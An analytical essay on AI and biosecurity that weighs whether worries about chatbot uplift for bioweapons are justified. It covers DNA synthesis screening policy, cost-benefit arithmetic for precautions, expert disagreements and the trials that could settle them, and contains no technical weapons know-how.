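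### What attention to the lone virus-maker leaves out

Money and expert time spent on one danger are not available for another. Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who works on biosecurity at a British think tank, made a similar argument in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, a February 2026 essay for TIME.

Hersman and Nelson accept that the barriers to engineering a pandemic have fallen, and they welcome AI companies' attention to it. But they complain that the companies and their advisers are "overly focused on a single 'lone wolf virus terrorist' model". They say that states and terrorist groups get much less scrutiny than individuals, and that chemical weapons, explosives and biological agents that do not spread from person to person get much less than contagious viruses. These weapons could still kill many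 people.

Tests about viruses cannot fill the second gap, because making a chemical weapon involves entirely different technical steps, and a model that is harmless on one test could be dangerous on the other. Hersman and Nelson want separate safety tests for each type of weapon, and they criticise companies that publish results about pandemics but give no details about chemical or improvised explosive attacks. They add that someone who asks AI about a chemical attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one, so companies that neglect the smaller threats could also miss early signs of the larger one. They offer no cases of such a progression, though Aum Shinrikyo, the sect that released sarin in Tokyo, pursued both kinds of weapon.

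The Verge's test of Fable 5 partly supports their complaint. The model described TNT and the use of chlorine as a chemical weapon but would not explain asthma drugs. Its answers about TNT and chlorine were general knowledge and probably helped nobody, and it refused to discuss sarin. Still, Anthropic had evidently applied a much broader filter to biology than to explosives. The company has since done better on the neglect of states. One of the five cases it disclosed in September came from a military research institute.

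They propose partnerships between officials with secret intelligence and companies with records of suspicious use. Mauroni agrees with much of their diagnosis but doubts that the partnerships will ever happen. He would rather gather intelligence on particular states and groups than regulate AI. He also asks how much the US government should spend on a "remote chance of technical extremism" compared with a far more probable natural pandemic that could affect tens of millions of people.

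In a War on the Rocks article that Mauroni quotes at length, Junaid Nabi of RAND makes nearly the opposite complaint, that spending on natural pandemics crowds out defence against deliberate attacks. He cites more than $500 million for tracking the genetics of natural pathogens and almost $10 billion for expanding the national medical stockpile, and says that neither is well suited to AI-designed agents. Both men want to separate natural outbreaks from deliberate ones, but they disagree about which gets too much money, so opportunity cost does not automatically favour the sceptics.

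Overestimating the risk from AI could also draw attention away from laboratory accidents. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) reports that the advances behind new medicines are also raising the risk of a catastrophic laboratory accident, though experts dispute how large that risk is.

David Manheim and Batalis agree that most of the useful measures have nothing to do with AI. These include vaccines, disease surveillance and hospitals with spare capacity. The United States has been cutting some of them. In August 2025 its health department announced that it was ending 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million.

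But worry about AI did not cause those cuts. An opportunity cost is real only if the money or attention would otherwise have gone to something better, and there is little reason to think that an administration that was ending vaccine projects would have kept them if people had talked less about AI risk. The argument is stronger for specialists' time, because few people can design a good biosecurity trial and each can work on only one thing at a time.

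### What worry about AI has paid for

Defenders of the warnings reply that fear of AI has attracted money and rules that would help in any outbreak. In autumn 2026 Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government money, as part of a £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more, and that Google DeepMind will work closely with the lab and try to give it access to DeepMind's models. The lab will use AI to understand diseases and speed up the discovery of medicines and vaccines, and try to ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon.

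The first aim would be worth pursuing even if no terrorist ever used a chatbot. It also fits the argument in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that AI's contribution to solutions deserves at least as much attention as its threats. But the split between the two aims matters, because money for testing chatbots does little against a natural epidemic. The figure for the companies' contribution is a maximum, and some of the money could go to work they would have done anyway. The lab will also depend on companies whose products it has to judge.

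The American rules are easier to assess. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy on checking orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that scientists who receive federal money for life-science research will have to buy from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check orders with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, confirm who their customers are, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop machines that make DNA in the lab. It takes full effect in October 2027.

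Specialists gave the policy qualified praise, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of an article in Science. Drew Endy called the move from voluntary to verified checks real progress, but doubted that NIST would have enough money to do so much work in a short time. Kevin Esvelt welcomed the policy because it would make DNA harder to misuse, but he found some of the key wording vague and wanted suppliers to check all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins considered the checks necessary but "only one of many tools". She wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital readiness, which would help in a natural or deliberate pandemic.

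NTI calls the system workable but regrets that it applies only to recipients of federal research money. It proposes a law that covers every supplier, which would also last longer than the present policy because a later administration can revise the policy. Even a national law would leave out much of the market, since China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful that foreign companies will adopt American standards to keep selling to American customers.

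The policy also burdens researchers. A scientist who breaks the rules could lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole institution. Esvelt expects the policy to create a lot of extra work for biosafety officers. Suppliers have already faced uncertainty. On 2 October, Ram (2026) wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that a stricter version of an earlier federal standard would apply from 13 October, although the promised guidance had not appeared. The White House announced the new policy 23 days after that deadline.

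Good design can keep these costs down. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) lists the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio's targets for DNA security by 2030. One is that more than 80% of suppliers should check both orders and customers. Another is that legitimate customers should still be able to get genetic material cheaply and with little trouble. A system that stopped attackers by making ordinary research slow and expensive would miss the second target.

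It is less clear how much worry about AI contributed to the American policy. ChinaTalk reports that biosecurity had largely dropped off the administration's agenda until two AI controversies in 2026 revived interest in it, and leading AI companies had asked for compulsory checks in June. But the executive order that required the policy dates from May 2025 and concerns the safety of biological research in general. Hopkins attributes the political momentum to national security concerns in both parties, support from the DNA industry and a series of biosecurity incidents. Worry about AI probably helped to get the rules written, but they might have been written anyway.

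### When a precaution is worth its price

Some of these arguments can be put into figures. A precaution pays for itself if it prevents more expected harm than it costs, so the smallest worthwhile reduction in yearly risk is:

reduction needed = yearly cost ÷ harm if the event happens

Suppose a measure costs $1 billion a year and the epidemic it guards against would cause $10 trillion of harm. Both figures are invented.

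$1 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 0.0001

The measure is worth its cost if it cuts the yearly probability by more than 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. That looks easy, because the Forecasting Research Institute's specialists put the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, and the measure would have to remove only a thirtieth of it.

The result depends heavily on the assumed harm:

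| Assumed harm | Reduction needed each year | Share of a 0.3% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 1 in 100 | More than all of it |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 1,000 | A third |
| $10 trillion | 1 in 10,000 | A thirtieth |
| $100 trillion | 1 in 100,000 | A three-hundredth |

For the smallest epidemic the specialists were asked about, $1 trillion may be a fairer figure than $10 trillion. A government that values preventing one death at $10 million would value preventing 100,000 deaths at $1 trillion, before counting any economic damage. At that figure, the measure would have to remove a third of the risk, which would be hard for any single precaution to do.

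Decontaminating postal buildings after the American anthrax letters of 2001 cost over $200 million, according to the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. Counting only that bill, a measure costing $1 billion a year would have to prevent about five such attacks every year to pay for itself. Past attacks have done too little harm to justify such a measure, so its supporters have to rely on the risk of a far worse catastrophe that has not happened.

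The starting probability matters as much as the harm. When the institute surveyed a second panel, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. With $10 trillion at stake, someone who believes the lower figure should reject the measure even if it eliminated the risk, because it would prevent only $500 million of expected harm a year. Someone who believes the higher figure should accept it if it removed a hundredth of the risk.

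The calculation is also easy to abuse. If the assumed harm is large enough, almost any precaution appears justified, and no study could check whether a measure had lowered a yearly probability by 1 in 100,000. Estimating the costs takes as much care as estimating the harm, because budgets usually leave out losses to science. If a $1 billion programme also delayed medical research worth $4 billion a year, the reduction in probability needed to justify it would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000.

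Passing the test does not settle the question of opportunity cost either, because a government may have ten measures that pass and money for three. Gronvall's vaccines and hospitals have an advantage here. Suppose that the chance of a natural pandemic causing $10 trillion of harm is 2% a year, and that better preparation would reduce the harm by 1%:

0.02 × 0.01 × $10 trillion = $2 billion a year

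The preparation would be worthwhile at a cost of $1 billion even if there were no risk of attack. A chatbot filter helps only against attacks, but it can be much cheaper. If running the filter and delaying research cost $100 million a year in total, the filter would need to cut the annual risk of a $10 trillion attack by only 1 in 100,000 to break even.

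## Finding what the disagreement turns on and what would settle it

Whether a precaution is worthwhile depends heavily on how likely a large attack is, and forecasters answering the same question have given probabilities that differ by a factor of more than a hundred. They disagree because they make different assumptions, but only some of those assumptions are cruxes, meaning points on which a change of mind would change someone's overall conclusion. Many of the points people argue over are not cruxes. For example, someone who believes that would-be attackers lack the patience for laboratory work could accept that chatbots explain biology very well and be no more worried than before.

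Six cruxes account for most of the distance between biosecurity specialists and AI-safety researchers:

1. Do attackers fail for lack of skill or for lack of knowledge?
2. Whose abilities matter most: those of novices, trained biologists or states?
3. How many people both want to attack with biology and could attempt it?
4. How fast will AI and automated laboratories improve?
5. How much should the worst case count?
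6. Who has to prove their case, those who warn or those who doubt?

Questions 1 to 4 are about facts, so evidence could narrow the disagreement over them. Questions 5 and 6 also depend on how much a person minds a small chance of disaster.

### How specialists answer these questions

Olvera thinks AI researchers start by looking for ways AI could help someone make a weapon, while biosecurity practitioners start by looking for whatever most limits the people who try. Both can be right about what they examine. If AI eases nine of a project's ten steps, a researcher has nine reasons for concern, but a practitioner can reply that the tenth step still stops everybody.

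Around 2023, 80,000 Hours held anonymous interviews with more than a dozen biosecurity specialists. According to its *What are experts in biosecurity worried about?*, they generally agreed that AI brings new risks but disagreed about how large and immediate those risks are.

One of the specialists said that people could use Google to find anything a language model told them, but saw some risk that AI would reduce the need for tacit knowledge. Another worried most about "meta" knowledge, or knowing what one needs to know. This specialist thought that most malicious people cannot think through a biological weapon as a whole, and that an AI might soon do it for them with little prompting. This inability is a separate barrier from a lack of manual skill or facts, and the Active Site trial did not test it because the researchers told participants what to achieve.

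They disagreed even more about speed. One told 80,000 Hours that technical work once expected to take decades might now take months or years. Another thought biology too messy for machine learning to master as it had mastered chess. A third had heard for 20 years that each new technology would turn everyone into a potential bioterrorist, and found the talk about AI "a little too alarmist". All of them were describing the models of about 2023. Later evidence has weakened the remark about Google most, since *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that novices with models did far better than novices with only the internet.

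Participants in the Washington roundtable of June 2025, who included staff from two congressional offices, were similarly split. Some thought AI could reduce the time and expertise that harmful research requires. Others answered that the need for tacit knowledge, variable experimental results and poor data still hold biology back, so nobody can say with confidence how quickly AI will translate into uplift. The Federation of American Scientists' summary attributes views to "several" participants or to "others" without giving counts, so it is good evidence that both views exist but little help in judging which is more common.

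The participants did agree that the main obstacle to good policy is a lack of evidence, because testing lags behind new models. They also warned against the opposite mistakes of assuming that an impressive answer on a screen means a real ability and assuming that today's bottlenecks will last.

The cruxes matter most for restrictions on AI models, because checks on orders for synthetic DNA and similar measures are useful whatever the answers.

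### Six factors and the evidence for each

Righetti built his 2025 model partly to find out which assumptions experts disagree about. It covers at most five people acting on their own, which excludes Aum Shinrikyo as well as governments. The full version multiplies six factors:

expected deaths a year = people × laboratory success × success against other obstacles × share who try × chance of an epidemic × deaths in an epidemic

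He also rated the evidence for each factor.

| Factor | Righetti's rating of the evidence | Crux it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| People with relevant education and enough money | High | Which actor |
| Share who could do the laboratory work | Low | Skill or knowledge |
| Share of those who would overcome other obstacles, such as the police | Medium | Skill or knowledge |
| Share who try in a given year | Low | How many would try |
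| Chance that a release starts an epidemic | Low | Worst case |
| Deaths if it does | High | Worst case |

The Active Site trial bears on laboratory success, and RAND's 2024 study of attack plans bears on the other obstacles. No trial of an AI model measures how many people would try. (Anyone who looks up the report should know that its summary tables label the row for other obstacles as the share "caught or stopped", although the calculation treats it as the share who succeed.)

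The "high" rating for deaths seems overstated. Righetti relies on records of natural pandemics, since nobody has caused an epidemic on purpose. Most of the estimates he compares give an average of 1 to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the averages to between 0.4 and 1.1 million. Much of the expected loss therefore comes from these very large epidemics, which may never have a deliberate equivalent.

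Righetti's central estimates are about 2,000 expected deaths a year without further help from AI, and 14,000 if AI passes his thresholds for coaching people in laboratory work and planning. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed his work and made their own estimates. The specialists included Kathleen Vogel, who has written critically about claims of biological threats, and Rocco Casagrande, who was alarmed by his own tests of chatbots. The reviewers' median estimates were close to Righetti's, but they had read a draft of his reasoning first, which probably pulled their answers towards his.

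The medians don't show how widely the reviewers disagreed. For some factors, one reviewer's whole range of plausible values lay above another's. The typical range was also wider for quantities that are harder to count. It spanned about a factor of 10 for the number of capable people, 100 for the risk of an epidemic and 1,000 for expected deaths.

### Why intent can outweigh uplift

A shorter multiplication with invented figures shows how much one disputed factor can matter. Suppose that 50,000 people are capable of an attack, that one in a million of them tries in a given year, and that one attempt in five succeeds:

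50,000 × 0.000001 × 0.2 = 0.01 successful attacks a year, or one a century

Now suppose that AI makes attempts 1.4 times as likely to succeed, which is about the size of the pooled estimate from the novice trial. The success rate rises from 20% to 28%, and the expected number of attacks rises to 1.4 a century. A hundredfold dispute about the share who try has a much larger effect:

| Share of capable people who try each year | Attacks per century without AI | Attacks per century with AI |
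|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 1.4 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 14 |

Someone who accepts the bottom row and thinks AI gives no uplift expects 10 attacks a century. Someone who accepts the top row and the full uplift expects 0.14, about 70 times fewer. If either persuaded the other about AI, the gap between their estimates would grow from about 70-fold to 100-fold.

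The assumed level of intent also affects how much risk AI adds. The same uplift produces 0.04 extra attacks a century in the top row and 4 in the bottom row. People who care only about marginal risk therefore still have to address the question of intent.

Uplift could still grow large enough to matter more. If AI improved several separate steps by a factor of 1.4 each, the gains would multiply, but matching a hundredfold difference would take about 14 such steps. An uplift that multiplied the number of capable people elevenfold, as in Righetti's scenario, would matter a great deal even to someone who thinks attackers are rare.

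More people might also try if the work were easier. Righetti points out that a person who expects a 1% chance of success after a year is less likely to start than one who expects a 20% chance after three months. In his simulations, if STEM graduates' success rate in the laboratory rises to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If the share of graduates who try rises to one in a million but their skill does not, expected deaths stay below 33,000. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000. So a sceptic about skill and a sceptic about intent may each be right about one change alone, while both underestimate the combined effect.

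### How many people would try

The hundredfold range in the invented example is close to a real one. Righetti's 90% range for people with laboratory doctorates in biology runs from 0.03 to 3 serious attempts per million people a year, where a serious attempt involves at least a month's effort. The number of capable people is also uncertain. Olvera reports two specialists' estimates for the United States, which differ by a factor of about a hundred.

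Righetti estimated intent in several ways. He got about 0.01 attempts per million science graduates a year from recorded cases of people who sought chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and about 0.1 from a comparison with assassination attempts on American presidents. The specialists and superforecasters he surveyed gave much higher figures, from 1 to 100 per million for trained biologists. He treated these as an upper limit because some were so high that he suspected people had misread the question. He may be right, but this choice lowers the estimated risk considerably, and a more worried analyst could have given the survey more weight.

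The public record is also incomplete. American local police are not required to report every ideologically motivated plot they stop. Righetti counts about eight public incidents involving ricin in the United States this century, roughly one every three years, but some specialists felt strongly that the real figure was more than ten a year. Intent also changes over time. Jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 during the 2010s, so a rate based on quiet years may not predict the next decade well.

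Righetti estimates that about half of would-be attackers give up with each doubling of the time a project requires. Of those willing to work for one month, about 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six and 8% for a year. This partly answers the complaint that the eight-week novice trial was too short, because few attackers would last much longer. But his estimates are based mostly on shootings and bombings, and the few who persist are the most likely to succeed.

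### Which people matter depends on the answer about skill

Fewer than one in a thousand of the people in Righetti's model have laboratory doctorates. But multiplying his central figures for each group gives them about three-quarters of expected attacks before AI passes his thresholds, because they are more likely to succeed and, he assumes, more likely to try. In his scenario with AI, their share falls to about a fifth, and STEM graduates account for about three-fifths.

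How much novices matter therefore depends on whether AI can teach them laboratory work. If AI doubled trained biologists' laboratory success and helped no one else, the yearly risk of an epidemic would rise from 0.16% to about 0.28% by the same calculation. If AI helped everyone, as his scenario assumes, the risk would be about 1.1%. State programmes could change these estimates again.

The answer about skill may also change over time. In a paper written for the roundtable, Yong-Bee Lim of the Federation of American Scientists describes cloud laboratories, largely automated sites where scientists can run some whole experiments remotely. In another roundtable paper, Hamza Chaudhry warns that AI planning combined with such automation could remove the need for trained people. The sceptics' argument that living material is hard to handle could therefore hold for today's novices but no longer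 hold by 2030. How soon that happens depends on what the robots can do without skilled staff, which researchers can measure with harmless experiments.

### Evidence that could move each side

The observations in this table could shift a fair-minded person in either direction.

| Crux | Would raise concern | Would lower concern | Is it safe to obtain? | Who could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
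| Skill or knowledge | In a repeat of the novice trial with 2026 models, the model group finishes the core tasks at least twice as often as the internet group | A trial large enough to detect a doubling finds none, although the models' advice was correct | Yes, with harmless materials | Active Site, government AI institutes |
| Which actor | In a bench trial, trained biologists with models finish unfamiliar harmless projects much more often | Models save them only a little time | Yes, with harmless projects | Universities, national laboratories |
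| How many would try | Published near-miss data show many serious attempts that failed for lack of know-how | The data show few attempts, most of them abandoned for lack of interest | Yes, as delayed totals without names or methods | Police, security services |
| How fast AI and automation improve | Progress beats scored forecasts, and untrained people get harmless experiments done by robots | Progress falls short of forecasts, and robots still need skilled staff | Yes | Forecasting institutes, automated laboratories |
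| How much the worst case counts | AI designs work for bacterial viruses unlike any well-studied one | Success remains limited to close relatives of well-studied viruses | Only in part, with viruses that infect bacteria | University laboratories |
| Who bears the burden of proof | None | None | Observation cannot settle it | Legislators, voters |

Active Site, a non-profit, says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that it is committed to repeating its novice trial. The first trial is good evidence that others can run one safely. An ethics board and a biosafety committee approved it, safety officers oversaw the participants, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* records that an advisory board weighed the risks before authorising publication.

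A third group would make the repeat more informative. Its members would get expert-checked instructions for the harmless tasks. If they also failed, the likely barrier would be a lack of hands-on skill. If most of them succeeded, the 2025 novices had probably failed largely because of bad advice.

Most of the forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed expect little change, and the middle half of their forecasts for the model group in a 2026 repeat ran from 6% to 7.5%. A result of 15% would therefore surprise at least three-quarters of them. Where people need constant evidence, METR suggests that a trial could run continuously, recruiting new participants as developers release new models.

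METR wants researchers to start piloting bench trials with trained biologists now, but warns that they will be harder to run than novice trials. Experts are hard to recruit, success at new research is hard to define, and work with dangerous uses needs closer oversight. A first trial could avoid some of these problems by using harmless projects that none of the participants had attempted. Each biologist could do two, one with a model and one without, in random order. Comparing each biologist's two results would remove much of the variation between individuals, so the trial could use fewer people. Active Site thinks its method could extend to doctoral students.

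Routine tasks would be a poor choice, because trained people would complete most of them without help, leaving little room for the model to improve their success rate. Measuring the time taken as well would help, because a model that cut six months' work to two might make more people willing to finish, even if it did not change what they could eventually achieve.

Security services could publish near-miss data each year, giving the number of serious attempts and, for each one, the stage it reached, the suspect's training, whether AI was involved and why the attempt stopped. Roundtable participants similarly proposed publishing general findings from tests and sharing sensitive details through protected channels.

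Even a rough count of attempts would help. If Righetti's rates of intent apply to everyone in his three groups, including those who would fail, they imply two or three serious attempts a year worldwide. Using all his low figures gives fewer than one a year, and using all his high figures gives more than 60. A few years of counting could distinguish between these estimates. The counters would have to agree on what makes an attempt serious, because including hoaxes could inflate the total many times over.

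Forecasts of trial results, test scores and the number of reported incidents can be scored within months. Parry and colleagues scored people on 12 such questions about the novice trial. A long public record of forecasts would show whose judgement improves with evidence, and it would stop people on either side from revising their predictions afterwards.

However, success on those questions may not carry over to rare disasters, and forecasters can agree and still be wrong. Their outbreak estimates moved noticeably closer together after they saw the trial's result and one another's answers, but people can also converge by copying each other.

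### What no ethical experiment can settle

Researchers cannot run an experiment that makes people want to commit a massacre, so evidence about intent will always come from records, interviews and intelligence. A laboratory trial can measure how much a model helps volunteers pursue a harmless goal, but those volunteers do not fear arrest and did not choose the project out of hatred.

The worst case is even harder to study, because only a release could prove how well a new human pathogen spreads. Specialists and superforecasters in Righetti's survey fell into two groups, one confident that a design capable of starting an epidemic already exists and the other doubtful. Work on viruses that infect bacteria can show what design tools can do, but it cannot show which group is right or how large the largest epidemics would be, and much of the expected loss depends on that size.

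Experiments also cannot reveal what a secret state programme is doing, so governments would need inspections or intelligence to find out. Lim adds that, besides technology, researchers should track military doctrine, strategy and norms, which affect whether a state would find biological weapons acceptable. A change of doctrine could raise the danger without any change in AI.

Where the burden of proof should lie depends on values as well as evidence. Restricting a model without proof of danger hinders science, perhaps for no benefit, but waiting for proof risks acting too late. METR advises building safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because they take months to develop, and thinking beforehand about which results should trigger their use.

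Opponents could apply the same idea to each other. Before a repeat of the novice trial, a developer and a sceptic might agree that the developer will tighten its safeguards if models at least double the success rate, and loosen its filters on ordinary biology questions if the trial rules out a doubling. Each would have promised in advance to accept a result they might not like, though they would still disagree about intent and the worst case.
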